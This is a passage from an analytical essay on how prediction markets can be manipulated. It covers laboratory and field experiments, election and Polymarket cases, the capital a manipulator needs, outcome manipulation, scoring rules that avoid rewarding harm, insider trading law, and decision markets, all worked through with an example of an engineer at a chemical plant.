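Informed traders must also have enough money to trade more when a manipulator adds noise. An earlier draft, *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (2004), assumes risk-neutral traders, who accept bets of any size if the odds are good. An engineer with $20 to spend can't double her orders when the noise doubles. Each contract she buys then moves the price half as much, so the manipulator has made the price less accurate.

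Finally, somebody other than the manipulator must know the truth or be able to find out. Bigger profits might persuade a meteorologist to study a hurricane more closely, but they won't give outsiders access to the plant. A commenter on Hanson's post asked how an insider could prove that she isn't a manipulator if nobody else can check her information, which is the central difficulty for a single engineer buying accident contracts.

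### When nobody knows who has a stake

Whether an insider can prove that her news is good depends largely on what the other traders know about her motives. Suppose a company runs a market on whether a new pump will pass its safety test. A logarithmic market maker with b = 100 opens the price at 50 cents. The pump's designer trades first. She has either good news, which puts the chance of passing at 60%, or bad news, which puts it at 40%. A second trader, who knows only what he can infer from her trade, then sets the final price. The designer's bonus rises by $1 for every cent the final price rises.

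A designer with bad news loses $8.11 on average by moving the price to 60 cents instead of 40, but she adds $20 to her bonus if the second trader believes her. He therefore can't take a price of 60 cents as proof of good news. A designer with good news can prove it by moving the price to 71 cents, which costs her only $2.76 on average compared with an honest trade. The same move would cost a designer with bad news $20.67 on average, more than the $20 it could add to her bonus. The second trader understands this and brings the price back to 60 cents, the price that the good news justifies.

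Now suppose only some designers have a bonus and the second trader can't tell which. A designer with good news and no bonus has no reason to overpay, so she stops at 60 cents. A designer with bad news and a bonus can imitate her. If the second trader thinks the two are equally likely, he moves the price from 60 cents back to 50, so the honest designer's good news has no effect on the final price. The imitator still gains, because she gives up $8.11 to earn $10 more in bonus.

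Chen, Gao and colleagues (2011), in *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, find the same contrast in a more general model. When everyone knows about one trader's outside stake, there is often an equilibrium in which the market uses all the traders' information, because that trader makes a costly trade to earn the others' trust. When the stake is uncertain and large enough, no trade can earn that trust.

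The manager's stake in a low price is obvious, so traders can allow for it. They know much less about an anonymous buyer whose purchases imply that the plant is dangerous. The buyer might be an engineer, but could also be a competitor or an investor who has bet that the company's shares will fall.

### What happened in laboratories

Experimenters can give some traders a reason to manipulate prices and then compare those prices with a true value that only the experimenters know. In a 2006 experiment by Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter, an asset paid one of three amounts. Half the traders learned one of the two amounts it would not pay, and the other half learned the second, so their combined information identified the amount it would pay. In some sessions, certain traders earned a bonus that rose with the median price. The other traders knew that these traders wanted to raise the price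 and allowed for it, so the manipulation failed.

Oprea and colleagues then added observers, who watched the trading and guessed whether an asset was worth 0 or 100. Manipulators earned more when more observers guessed a particular answer. The manipulators tried to mislead the observers, but there was no evidence that the guesses became less accurate.

Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, point out that the manipulators in both earlier experiments were rather weak. They bore their own trading losses, and each would have preferred to leave the expensive trades to the others. Deck and colleagues deliberately favoured the manipulators. They gave them plenty of cash, told them the asset's true value and paid them only according to how much money the observers put on the wrong answer, so trading losses did not reduce their pay.

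In an experiment by Deck and colleagues, manipulators left prices with no information, and inexperienced observers did worse than if they had ignored the market, according to a later summary by Choo, Kaplan and Zultan. The experiment had only one session for each version, so it shows that manipulation can succeed but not how often it would. Deck and colleagues found that unfilled offers to buy and sell remained informative, because the manipulators mainly influenced completed trades. An inspector might therefore learn more from these offers than from the latest price.

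Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, studied how decision-makers respond to manipulation. Each of their 14 sessions had eight traders and four managers, with a contract on each of three possible states of the world. The managers watched the prices and then voted for one of three policies or for doing nothing. A policy earned them 400 points if it matched the true state and lost them 400 if it didn't, while doing nothing earned them 100. In some rounds, two of the traders earned 1,000 points if the managers chose a policy those traders knew was wrong.

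The highest price identified the true state in more than 90% of markets without manipulators. With manipulators, it did so in 75% of markets when everyone knew they were present and in 68% when people knew only that there was a 50% chance of manipulators. The manipulators lost money on their trades, but overall they earned more than twice what they would have made by doing nothing.

The manipulators mostly succeeded in hiding the right answer rather than in making the wrong one look best. That was often enough, because the managers lost confidence. In rounds where the managers thought there might be manipulators but there were none, the price was almost always right, yet the managers gave up 37% of what they could have gained by following it. In rounds with manipulators, the managers would still have done well on average by following the highest price. But they followed it so rarely, and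 chose wrong policies so often, that they earned less than if they had always done nothing.

The plant manager may therefore not need to get the price back to 0.2 cents. If inspectors merely suspect that people are manipulating the price, they may ignore it and return to the official figure.

### Random trades in 817 markets

Laboratory markets last a few minutes and use students who have no other source of information. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested manipulation on Manifold, whose users could convert their play money into donations to charity. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly divided 817 markets into three groups. They bought "yes" in one group until the price rose by 5 percentage points, bought "no" in another until it fell by 5, and left the third alone. Because the groups were assigned at random, later differences between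 their average prices measure the effect of the trades.

| Time after the trade | Gap between the "yes" and "no" groups | Share of the gap that had disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | about 10 points | none |
| 1 week | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

Other traders corrected the price quickly at first and then much more slowly. More than half of the gap remained two months later, even though the trades that caused it contained no information.

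The gap shrank more in markets with more traders. In markets with more than the median number of traders, 33% of it disappeared within a week, compared with 17% in the others. Over the same period, 47% of it disappeared for questions that also appeared on the forecasting site Metaculus, compared with 23% for other questions, though this difference could be due to chance. An outside estimate probably helps because it lets traders see that the price has moved for no reason.

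Random bets can have a lasting effect on the price even if traders don't mistake them for news. Rasooly and Rozzi simulated a market with 11 traders whose beliefs were spread evenly from 0 to 100% and who learned nothing from the price. After a 5-point push, the price went only about 40% of the way back. Each trader had limited money and disliked risk, so together they didn't bet enough to undo the push completely. The effect lasts longer if traders learn from the price, and if they adopt the market price as their own belief, none of the push disappears.

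In a second experiment, Rasooly and Rozzi used real money. They pushed the price up or down by 4 points in 110 Manifold markets that paid out in a currency convertible into dollars, spending an average of $15.72 per trade. The initial 8-point gap between the two groups shrank substantially over the following days, perhaps faster than in the play-money markets, but prices stayed higher in the markets pushed up on every day they recorded. Manifold suspended trading in most of these markets on the last day of the study, so some have only six days of price data instead of the planned seven.

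The markets in the main experiment were very small, averaging 27 traders each. Rasooly and Rozzi left out any that would have cost more than 200 units of play money (worth $2 in donations) to move. This excluded many markets with prices near zero or 100%, so the results provide little evidence about contracts that cost 2 cents. They also provide no direct evidence about the largest exchanges. In the experiment, prices corrected faster in more active markets. In the model, however, a push of a given size would last longer in a market with more money in it, because undoing it would take more money and traders would be more likely to think it came from someone with information.

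An older field experiment reached the opposite conclusion. Colin Camerer placed large bets on randomly chosen racehorses and cancelled them, at no cost to himself, about 12 minutes later. The effect on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes. Racetrack odds depend only on how much money is on each horse, so cancelling the bets removed their direct effect, and any lasting effect had to come from other bettors who had followed. Rasooly and Rozzi left their bets in place. They also suggest that racetrack bettors broadly agree on what the odds should be, since horses race repeatedly. People asked about a war or a new technology have much less evidence to use, and people asked about sticking valves at a particular plant have almost none.

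### Attempts on election markets

Politicians and their supporters have been trying to manipulate election markets for more than a century. Candidates have bet on themselves to look more likely to win. Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf examined such attempts in early twentieth-century American markets and in later markets. They found that prices usually moved at first but soon returned close to their earlier levels. In the 1999 Berlin state election, a party openly asked its supporters to buy its contracts, and the price rose briefly.

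Although reassuring, this record probably makes manipulation look harder than it is. Historians are most likely to find the clumsy attempts, because careful manipulators hide what they are doing. They also can't know how the price would have moved without manipulation. If new information would have moved a price from 40 to 30 cents and a manipulator held it at 40, the records show no change.

One trader may have tried to push up Mitt Romney's price on Intrade before the 2012 presidential election. David Rothschild and Rajiv Sethi studied Intrade's trades from the last two weeks before the election and found that this trader had placed about a third of all the money bet on Romney, and lost close to $4 million. Romney's price stayed higher on Intrade than on the British exchange Betfair, and a trader who merely believed Romney would win would have bought where the contracts were cheaper. Nobody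 has established the motive, however, and the trader might have been hedging or unable to use Betfair, which did not accept American customers.

If it was manipulation, it partly worked, because Intrade's visitors saw a closer race than Betfair's did for two weeks. Anyone who compared the two prices could see the discrepancy, but a market on one chemical plant would have no second exchange for comparison.

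The best-known large bettor of 2024 looks much less like a manipulator. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) reports that a French trader bet $45 million on Donald Trump on Polymarket and pushed up Trump's price. Many commentators suspected that he wanted to make Trump look like the favourite. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that he only wanted to make money and thought polls were missing some of Trump's support. He had paid for his own polls, which asked people how they expected their neighbours to vote.

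The trader won tens of millions of dollars, but that isn't good evidence of his motive, since a manipulator can be lucky. How he traded is better evidence. Other traders had begun to raise their prices when they saw him buying, so he split his purchases among several accounts to hide them and keep the price low. A manipulator would have wanted the purchases to raise the price as much as possible.

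### Trading with oneself

Wash trading can mislead people without changing the price. Readers often take high volume as a sign that many traders have tested a price, and a wash trader can create volume by passing the same contracts back and forth. In 2025, researchers at Columbia University, including Sethi, looked for groups of Polymarket accounts that traded mostly with one another and rarely kept a position for long. They estimated that such trading made up about a quarter of the exchange's volume over three years, and close to 60% in the peak weeks, around the end of 2024.

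Polymarket charged almost no trading fees at the time, so wash trading was nearly free. Many of the traders were probably hoping to earn the new digital tokens that cryptocurrency companies sometimes give their most active users, rather than trying to mislead anyone. Wash trading does the same harm whatever the motive. A plant manager who wanted to make a false price look credible could sell to himself at 0.2 cents all year, and an inspector would see a busy market that seemed to confirm the official figure. The manager would risk losing money only if he left an offer open that the engineer could accept.

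### Traders with most of the money

To find out how much money a manipulator needs, Smart and colleagues simulated an election market in which 100 well-informed traders bet against one "whale", a trader with far more money than the others and a fixed, mistaken view of the outcome. The whale needed about 40% of all the money in the market to cause a meaningful error. Well-informed traders made good profits at the whale's expense, as Hanson's argument predicts.

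They also derive a simple formula. Let η be the true probability, W the whale's valuation, m the price and ρ the whale's share of the money. In the simplified model, a trader's order is proportional to his money multiplied by the gap between his valuation and the price. The price settles when orders to buy and sell cancel out:

(1 − ρ)(η − m) + ρ(W − m) = 0

which gives

m − η = ρ(W − η).

The error in the price equals the whale's share of the money times the error in the whale's valuation. If a whale has 40% of the money and values a contract at 60 cents when it is worth 50, the price rises to 54 cents. The formula has no threshold, so a whale with less money also causes an error, but in the simulation that error is hard to see among the ordinary fluctuations.

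Suppose the true risk at the plant is 2% and all the other traders know it. If the manager trades as though the contract were worthless, he needs 90% of the money to hold the price at 0.2 cents. With half the money, he can only lower it to 1 cent.

In the model, ordinary traders keep receiving new information about the truth, which favors the market. Smart and colleagues also tested traders who partly copy the market price. Small or moderate copying had little effect on how fast the price recovered, but extreme copying slowed the recovery and made the price swing back and forth.

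### What it would cost to keep the accident price down

The formula gives the manager's share of the money but not the amount. That depends on how much the buyers bring. Suppose that the manager offers to sell any number of contracts at 0.2 cents and that the true risk is 2%. He has to deposit 99.8 cents for each contract he sells:

| Money that informed buyers spend | Contracts they buy | Manager's deposit | Manager's average loss |
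|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 10,000 | $9,980 | $180 |
| $1,000 | 500,000 | $499,000 | $9,000 |
| $100,000 | 50 million | $49.9 million | $900,000 |

For every dollar the buyers spend, the seller expects to lose $9 and has to tie up $499. The deposit is the main obstacle. For a company that wants to avoid a repair that costs $5 million a year, an average loss of $9,000 is trivial. In 98 years out of 100, it would get its deposit back and keep the buyers' $1,000, and on Kalshi it might also earn interest on the deposit. But few plant managers could put up $49.9 million without explaining why.

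Pushing the price up takes much less money. Suppose the official figure of 0.2% is right, and an investor who has bet against the company's shares wants the public to see a price of 2 cents. He spends $1,000 on 50,000 contracts at that price. Sellers have to deposit $49,000 to earn an expected $900, or about 1.8% over the year before any interest, so many won't bother. In a market for rare events, creating a false alarm therefore takes less money than creating false reassurance, as long as somebody informed is ready to buy when the price is too low.

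Under a logarithmic market maker, a larger subsidy, set by the parameter b, raises the cost of both the manager's pushes and the engineer's corrections. With b = 100, the manager must deposit $230 to bring the price down from 2 cents to 0.2 cents, and he loses $2.82 on average. With b = 6,400, he must deposit about $14,700 and loses about $180 on average. The engineer can then raise the price again for about $117, and he has to pay again to bring it back down.

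Data from real markets point to similarly modest sums. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, estimated the net buying or selling associated with a 5-point change in price. The median was $5,171 in the least prominent fifth of markets and $56,927 in the most prominent fifth. If the relationship were linear, a 1.8-point change in an obscure market would take about $1,900, but this is only a rough guide because prices may respond very differently near zero. The estimates also leave out the 57% of contracts in which trading had no reliably detectable effect on price. The figures measure the money traded, much of which a manipulator could recover by selling later.

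Ibrahim and Zaki find that journalists seldom quote obscure markets, which gives some protection against manipulation. Within a week, news articles had cited 0.55% of large price moves in the least prominent markets, compared with 6.93% in the most prominent. The cost of a move divided by its chance of being cited was between $0.7 million and $1 million at every level of prominence, so no group of markets was both cheap to move and widely quoted.

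This protection disappears if the manipulator's audience already watches the market. The plant's inspectors would look at its contract even if it was obscure, so the manager wouldn't have to pay for publicity.

The manager may not have to spend anything, because all these costs assume that informed buyers turn up with money. If the engineer has 1% of the money in the market and everyone else trusts the official figure, the formula gives a price of about 0.22 cents before the manager sells any contracts.

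## Traders who can influence the outcome or already know it

A trader with little money can still have a large effect on a market if she can change the event itself. Changing an event, or the ruling on it, to win a bet is called outcome manipulation. The fifth premise of the central argument was that the engineer can't cause the accident she bets on, but she works beside the valves every day and may be able to damage one. Other traders could correct a false price but not that kind of damage.

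### When the engineer would gain from an accident

Suppose an accident would cost the engineer $30,000 in lost wages, and a weekend of unpaid work on the valves would cut the risk from 2% to 0.2%. The work lowers her expected loss by 1.8% of $30,000, or $540. If she values her weekend at $450, she does the work, even if she cares about nobody else.

Suppose she now holds 10,000 accident contracts. An accident would cost her only $20,000 after the contracts pay out, so the work is worth $360 to her and she stays at home. The risk is then ten times what it would have been without her bet, even though she hasn't sabotaged anything. In general, if she holds N contracts, would lose L dollars in an accident before any payout, and can lower its probability by d, the work is worth d·(L − N) dollars to her.

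With more than 30,000 contracts, she would be better off if the accident happened. At 0.2 cents each, they would cost her about $60, which would buy only 120 contracts at 50 cents. She would have trouble buying that many, because sellers would have to deposit nearly $30,000 between them and few would offer so many contracts at that price. The risk of dying in the accident or going to prison for causing it might also deter her. But cheap contracts let people with very little money acquire a large financial interest in a disaster.

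This limits how much a market can safely pay for a warning. The engineer, buying at 0.2 cents, needs about 55,600 contracts to expect a profit of $1,000, so she would receive about $55,600 if there were an accident. A trader who pays 50 cents for contracts he values at 60 cents needs only 10,000 for the same expected profit.

Sellers have the opposite incentive, so the market gives people who warn of a danger a reason to cause it and people who deny the danger a reason to prevent it. A manager who has deposited $9,980 to sell 10,000 contracts has an added financial reason to fix the valves, although he would gain just as much by getting an accident classified as minor.

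### Payments that never reward harm

A sponsor can try to design payments that give nobody a reason to cause the bad outcome. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, call such payments "principal-aligned", the principal being the sponsor. For a choice between an accident and a quiet year, the condition is that no report may earn more after an accident:

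S(r, 1) ≤ S(r, 0) for every report r.

In the tangent construction, the gap between these two payments is the slope of the curve G, so the curve must never slope upwards. The Brier score breaks this condition for reports above 50%. A reporter who says 90% scores 0.99 after an accident and 0.19 after a quiet year. The insurer can fix this by adding a bonus of 1 for every quiet year. The bonus doesn't depend on the report, so honesty remains the reporter's best choice.

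An engineer who honestly reports a 2% risk of an accident to the insurer has an incentive to prevent one, because the $1,000 Brier rule pays her $960 more in a year without an accident. A market can undermine that incentive because it pays for the change in score. If she raises the shared forecast from 0.2% to 2%, she gains $35.60 if there is an accident and loses 40 cents if there isn't. Under any strictly proper rule, a trader who raises the forecast does better if the event happens than if it doesn't.

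A bonus of $36 for a quiet year would cancel her financial interest in an accident. But the sponsor has to set the bonus before seeing her report, since a payment that varied with the report would distort it. The bonus therefore has to be $1,996, which is enough to cover the most alarming report she could make, 100%. Every other trader who might tamper with the valves needs a bonus too. With ten engineers, the sponsor would pay nearly $20,000 in each quiet year. Without the bonuses, the most the sponsor could lose in this market is $996.

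Shi and colleagues prove that this problem is general. In the worst case, a principal-aligned mechanism with n traders costs the sponsor a multiple of the ordinary cost, and that multiple grows in proportion to n. The sponsor could reduce each bonus to $196 by refusing reports above 10%, but then anyone who believed the risk was higher could not report it.

Deadlines raise the same problem, because the people who forecast when a job will be finished are often the ones doing it. Bacon, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting Your Own Effort*, start from a pair of simple payments, one of which rewards a manager for an accurate forecast. A worker and a manager can beat this scheme by agreeing on a late date and working slowly enough to hit it. Bacon and colleagues show that a score must reward accuracy and must also never rise when the work takes longer. For a job of at most ten weeks, one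 score that qualifies is

(10 − x)² − (x − f)²

where f is the forecast and x the time taken, both in weeks. A team that can finish in six weeks and honestly forecasts six scores 16. If it forecasts eight weeks and takes eight, it scores only 4.

### Accurate prices for events that traders have arranged

The damage also depends on how many of the people who decide an outcome trade on it. Suppose two supervisors will each rate a plant's safety as good or poor. A contract pays $1 if both say good, 50 cents if they disagree and nothing if both say poor. It opens at 50 cents under a logarithmic market maker with b = 100, and each supervisor may trade once before giving a rating.

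The first trader raises the price to 80 cents, which commits her to saying good, since she profits from a high payout. If the second trader also says good, he can earn $22.31 by moving the price to a dollar. If he says poor, the contract will pay 50 cents, and he can earn the same $22.31 by moving the price to 50 cents. If she had raised the price to 90 cents, he would have earned $51.08 by disagreeing and only $10.54 by agreeing. So she stops at 80, he agrees, and she earns $47.00. Together they take $69.31, the most that the sponsor can lose, without either having to consider whether the plant is safe.

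This is the collusive case in *Trading On A Rigged Game*, where Chakraborty and Das let the second person stay out of the market with some probability. If he stays out, he votes honestly. When he is likely enough to stay out, the first trader has to predict his vote, and her price reflects her real expectation of the outcome. When both are likely to trade, the price predicts the votes perfectly but does not reflect the opinions that the votes were supposed to express. A sponsor who checked only the accuracy of the final prices would not detect this problem.

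Chakraborty and Das note that Augur, a blockchain exchange, let the people who voted on outcomes also bet on them. Polymarket's token holders face a similar conflict of interest if they hold contracts in a market they vote on. In June 2026, a contract on peace with Iran with $345 million at stake (Dina 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*) depended on whether an interim agreement counted as "permanent" peace. A voter with a large position could earn far more from how "permanent" was defined than from any influence on the negotiations.

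The prospects for honest reports are better when traders already have a strong reason to behave in a certain way. Di, Dimitrov and He (2019), in *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets*, model two employees on a joint project who decide each week whether to work hard and then trade on whether the project will succeed, under the quadratic score. The employees loaf if hard work has a net cost to them and work hard if it has a net reward. In both cases they forecast honestly and do what they would have done without the market, provided the costs stay within a certain range. When effort and loafing cost the same, the market can change their behaviour and their reports may become dishonest.

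Truthful trading therefore doesn't guarantee a safe plant, because an engineer who would never have repaired the valves may bet on the result. But the model suggests that small stakes do little harm. If the engineer held 1,000 contracts instead of 10,000, the weekend's work would still be worth $522 to her, so she would do it. Di and colleagues assume that employers reward effort immediately and that each employee expects the other not to plan ahead, so a real workplace may be harder to protect.

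### Terrorism futures and bets on war

Critics of the Policy Analysis Market, the Pentagon's planned market on Middle Eastern politics, raised the same objection about terrorism in 2003. The market was to cover eight countries, mostly through measures such as political instability, economic growth and military activity. But the sample contracts on its website included one on the assassination of Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader. Two senators denounced the project as a way for terrorists to profit from their attacks, and the Pentagon dropped it a day later.

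Hanson has replied that traders could have won only tens of dollars each, and that anyone planning an attack could make much more in the stock market. This is a good answer by the engineer's arithmetic, since nobody who is willing to kill for money would do so for $50. But an intelligence officer with something to lose wouldn't risk his career for $50 either, so the market would have had to rely on people who enjoyed forecasting.

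His reply works less well for an anonymous market without betting limits. In the mid-1990s an American engineer, Jim Bell, proposed a pool of anonymous donations that would go to whoever correctly predicted the date of a named person's death, which the killer could do by choosing the date. An ordinary event contract can serve the same purpose if people who want someone dead keep offering to bet that he will survive, expecting their losses to pay the killer. Betting limits on each account don't prevent this if one person can open hundreds of accounts, so an exchange also has to know who its customers are.

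US law allows the CFTC to ban contracts on war, terrorism, assassination and unlawful activity if it finds them contrary to the public interest. Bloomberg Government's *Polymarket's War Bets Draw Lawmaker Backlash and Legal Scrutiny* (January 2026) reported that most platforms refused direct wagers on war, but that Polymarket offered a growing number. One contract, on American strikes on Iran, had drawn more than $18 million in trading.

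In March Polymarket listed a contract on whether anyone would detonate a nuclear weapon by various dates, then removed it within hours. Reports of the trading volume range from at least $650,000, in The Block's *Polymarket removes nuclear detonation market after backlash* (2026), to nearly $1 million, in 404 Media's *Polymarket Pulls Bet on Nuclear Detonation in 2026*. The risk of sabotage is one of the weaker objections to this contract, because the few people who could order a nuclear strike have much more at stake than a share of $1 million. The critics in The Block's article worried instead that people with secret information about military plans could profit from the contract.

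Small bets are more dangerous when ordinary people can affect the outcome. In April Polymarket removed a contract on American pilots whose aircraft had gone down in Iran, and conceded that "It should not have been posted" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Polymarket apologizes after letting users bet on downed U.S. pilots in Iran*). Somebody who had bet against a rescue and knew where a pilot was hiding could have won by telling the Iranian authorities. A few thousand dollars might be enough to tempt such a person.

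Similar contracts kept appearing. In October, Polymarket removed a contract on whether any of seven men accused of raping a Cornell student would face a felony sex charge (Cohen, 2026, *Polymarket removes contract allowing users to wager on fate of Cornell students*). It had drawn more than $450,000. The CFTC bans trading related to unlawful activity on Polymarket's American exchange, but this contract was on the company's international platform.

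### A Bitcoin price that traders could move

The best evidence of outcome manipulation comes from a contract on Bitcoin's price. From 12 February 2026, Polymarket ran a contract that paid $1 if the price was at least as high at the end of a five-minute period as at the start. The price came from a service that combined quotes from many exchanges. But prices on those exchanges stay close to one another, so a large order on Binance, the biggest, could move the combined price. A trader could buy the contract and then buy Bitcoin in the last few seconds, taking a small loss on the Bitcoin to win the bet.

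*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) tests for this pattern. In the last ten seconds before settlement, the imbalance between buying and selling on Binance was about 50% larger than before the contract existed. The increase was about 3.9 times as large in periods when the bet was still close to even, when a push is most likely to decide the result. In those periods, about a quarter of the final price move reversed within the next ten seconds, whereas a move caused by news should have lasted.

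Dai and colleagues singled out the tenth of periods with the largest late orders relative to their usual trading, 1,613 out of 16,073. When these orders went against a side that Polymarket traders had given at least a 90% chance, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% for such favourites in normal periods. At a price of 10 cents, a bet that wins 34% of the time returns $3.40 on average for every dollar.

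The researchers identified 821 accounts as likely manipulators, who made $8.2 million in those periods, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million. These figures need some caution because the researchers chose the accounts partly for having made money in those periods, and some may just have been lucky. Large late orders would also sometimes overturn a favourite even if the traders placing them had no bet. The timing of the jump, its concentration in close periods and the quick reversal are better evidence of intent.

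Differences in contract length and settlement rule provide another test. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract used the same prices but gave Bitcoin longer to move away from its starting price, so a small push was less likely to matter. The late imbalance in that contract rose by only about 7%. In August, a few weeks after the press reported the first version of the study, Polymarket began to settle on an average price. From 14 August it averaged over the last 60 seconds, so a push in the last ten seconds moved the settlement price only one-sixth as far. The late imbalance was 30% above its original level in the 79 days before the August change and 13% above it in the 79 days from 14 August, when the extra activity in close periods also disappeared. Accounts that had made $7.4 million from the suspicious periods before the change made $8,000 from such periods afterwards.

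American law already requires exchanges to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation", and the CFTC's staff repeated in 2026 that this applies to event contracts. The Bitcoin case shows that a contract's vulnerability to manipulation can depend on a detail of its rules. A contract on a factory's pollution would have the same weakness if it settled on a single reading, because a worker could change the reading by opening a vent for one minute. A monthly average would be much harder to move. Averaging would not protect a contract on whether an accident happens, because a trader would only need to cause one.

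### Insiders who only know

An insider may know how an event will turn out without having any power over it. A clerk who types up a military order knows the date of the operation but can't start it. The fifth premise holds for her, and the rest of the central argument may hold too. If she trades, she moves the price towards the truth.

Some defenders of prediction markets see such trading as the markets' purpose. Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, called it "cool" that his exchange creates a "financial incentive for people to go and divulge the information to the market". A letter to him in April from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) quotes the remark as evidence against him. The letter describes a trader who made more than $436,000 in January by betting on the removal of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, hours before American forces intervened. Another account made $553,000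 from a bet about Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, placed just before an airstrike killed him. In April several new accounts won hundreds of thousands of dollars by betting on a ceasefire with Iran when talks appeared to have collapsed.

Good timing alone doesn't prove that these traders had secret information. When thousands of people bet on the date of an attack, a few will probably choose the right day by chance. New accounts that place one large bet shortly before the event are more suspicious, but an investigator would still have to find out who owned them and what those people knew.

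Even if all of them were insiders, the public gained little from their trades, because everyone would have heard about the intervention in Venezuela within hours. The warning would have been most useful to the people under attack, and according to the letter, foreign intelligence services could watch for such bets. Landymore (2026) makes the same complaint in *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets*.

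Insiders can also make the market worse for everybody else. Suppose a dealer thinks an event has a 50% chance of happening, and 10% of the orders he receives come from people who know the outcome. The other 90% buy or sell at random. An order to buy then means a 55% chance that the event will happen, so to break even he has to sell at 55 cents and buy at 45. If 40% of the orders came from insiders, he would have to sell at 70 and buy at 30. At those prices, someone who thinks the chance is 60% has no reason to trade, and the market loses her information.

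It is less clear how often this happens. Dai and colleagues cite a 2026 study of Kalshi by Bartlett and O'Hara, in which the gap between buying and selling prices was only modestly wider where dealers faced better-informed traders. The dealers in those markets earned more, because other people bet too heavily on one side. So insiders don't seem to drive dealers away as long as careless bettors lose enough money to cover the profits of both. An accident market is unlikely to have enough of these bettors.

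### What the rules forbid

US derivatives law allows some trading on private knowledge. A grain company may trade on what it knows about its own harvest, because derivatives markets exist partly to let such companies hedge. But since 2011, a CFTC rule has forbidden people to trade on important non-public information that they obtained by deception or use in breach of a duty of trust. A separate law forbids federal employees to use non-public government information to trade derivatives.

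The platforms add their own restrictions. Kalshi's contract rules have commonly excluded people who work for the body whose figures settle the contract. Polymarket announced new rules against manipulation and the misuse of confidential information in March 2026. The Office of Senator Blumenthal called them "paltry, inadequate, and late". It wrote that Americans could easily get round the block on US users, and objected that the main platform didn't check customers' identities. Without those checks, an exchange can't easily enforce a rule against insiders.

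The engineer would probably break these rules by buying accident contracts. Her employer let her into the plant, where she saw the valves stick, and her employment contract very likely requires her to keep such things confidential. A stranger who overheard her complaining on a train might be free to trade. Whether a trade is legal depends on how the trader got the information, not on whether the public would benefit from having it.

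An early warning about the valves could save lives, and otherwise nobody may learn about them until the accident. In the case of the clerk with the military order, an early warning could have cost soldiers their lives, and the public would soon have learned about the operation anyway. But the same rule covers both women, because both would be using their employer's secrets for personal profit.

The engineer may have one lawful way to trade, which is to tell her managers first that she plans to bet on an accident at their plant. The CFTC modelled its rule on one for company shares, and under court decisions on that rule, a person who tells the owner of information that she intends to trade on it does not deceive him. She would lose her anonymity, however, and might still breach her contract. An employer could give all its staff permission in advance, as firms with internal markets do, but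 a company hiding a danger has little reason to.

Lawmakers could make an exception for information about hazards. They would then have to choose a limit on how much an employee could bet. If the limit were 10,000 contracts, she could expect to make $180, too little to make up for any serious risk to her job. If it were 100,000, she could expect to make $1,800, but she would receive $100,000 if there were an accident, more than three times the wages it would cost her.

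She can also report the hazard to safety inspectors without trading. American law forbids employers to punish workers for reporting hazards to inspectors, but it offers no such protection for buying contracts. The inspectors could pay her a reward if they found the valves faulty. She might then be tempted to damage a valve before the inspection, but she would no longer gain from an explosion. The drawback is that someone has to inspect the valves.

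## Markets whose prices decide what is done

An inspector who finds worn valves will order the plant to replace them, which makes an accident much less likely. A rising price can have the same effect if managers act on it. The sixth premise of the central argument was that a trader's report does not decide whether her bet is settled. That premise excludes most cases where a risk forecast is useful, because people usually want the forecast so they can change the outcome.

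### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Suppose the plant's managers will replace the valves if the accident contract reaches 1 cent, and that doing so cuts the risk from 2% to 0.2%. In the logarithmic market with b = 100, the engineer expected to make $2.82 by spending $1.82 on 232 contracts and raising the price to 2 cents. But if the managers replace the valves, those contracts are worth about 46 cents in total, and she expects to lose $1.36. She therefore expects to make money only if the managers ignore her warning.

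Other traders can work this out too. No price matches the risk that results from it. If the price is 1 cent or more, the managers will act and the contract is worth 0.2 cents, but if the price is lower, they won't act and the contract is worth 2 cents.

A more gradual response allows a stable price. Suppose the chance of a repair rises evenly from zero at a price of zero to certainty at 2 cents. A price of r cents then leads to a risk of 2 − 0.9r percent, so the price in cents equals the risk in percent at about 1.05. This price is a correct forecast given the 53% chance of a repair. But a manager who took it for the risk of leaving the valves alone would underestimate that 2% risk by almost half.

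### Bets that the exchange refunds

A conditional contract deals with this by refunding everybody if a stated condition isn't met. The engineer could buy a contract that pays $1 if there is an accident and returns her money if the company replaces the valves. She then has to consider only the risk with the old valves in place, so she would pay up to 2 cents.

Marginal Revolution's *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond!* (2026) shows how people have to estimate a decision's effect when there are no contracts conditional on it. After a scandal in July 2026, the market probability that Graham Platner, a Democratic candidate in Maine, would drop out rose from 9% to 96%, and the probability that the Democrats would win the election rose from 54% to 63%. Dividing the 9-point rise in the party's chances by the 0.87 rise in the probability that he would leave suggests that replacing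 him improved those chances by about 10 points. This assumes that the scandal affected the party's chances only by making him more likely to leave. Two conditional contracts, one on the Democrats winning if he stayed and one on them winning if he left, would have given an estimate before the scandal and without the division.

The refund keeps the engineer from losing money on a successful warning, but it also leaves her little to gain when the managers are likely to act on it. If there is a 99% chance that the managers will replace the valves once they see the price, she will almost certainly get her money back, and her expected profit falls from $2.82 to about 3 cents.

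A decision market runs one conditional contract for each option, and the organiser commits to choosing the option with the best price. Hanson proposed the idea in 1999 and later suggested governing countries this way, which he called futarchy. Weidener and Shilina (2025), in *Futarchy in decentralized science*, write that futarchy has been used little in practice, partly because institutions resist change and measurable goals are hard to define.

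### Talking down the better option

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company that has to invest in either solar or wind power. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a 40% chance. The last trader agrees about wind but knows that solar's chance is one-third.

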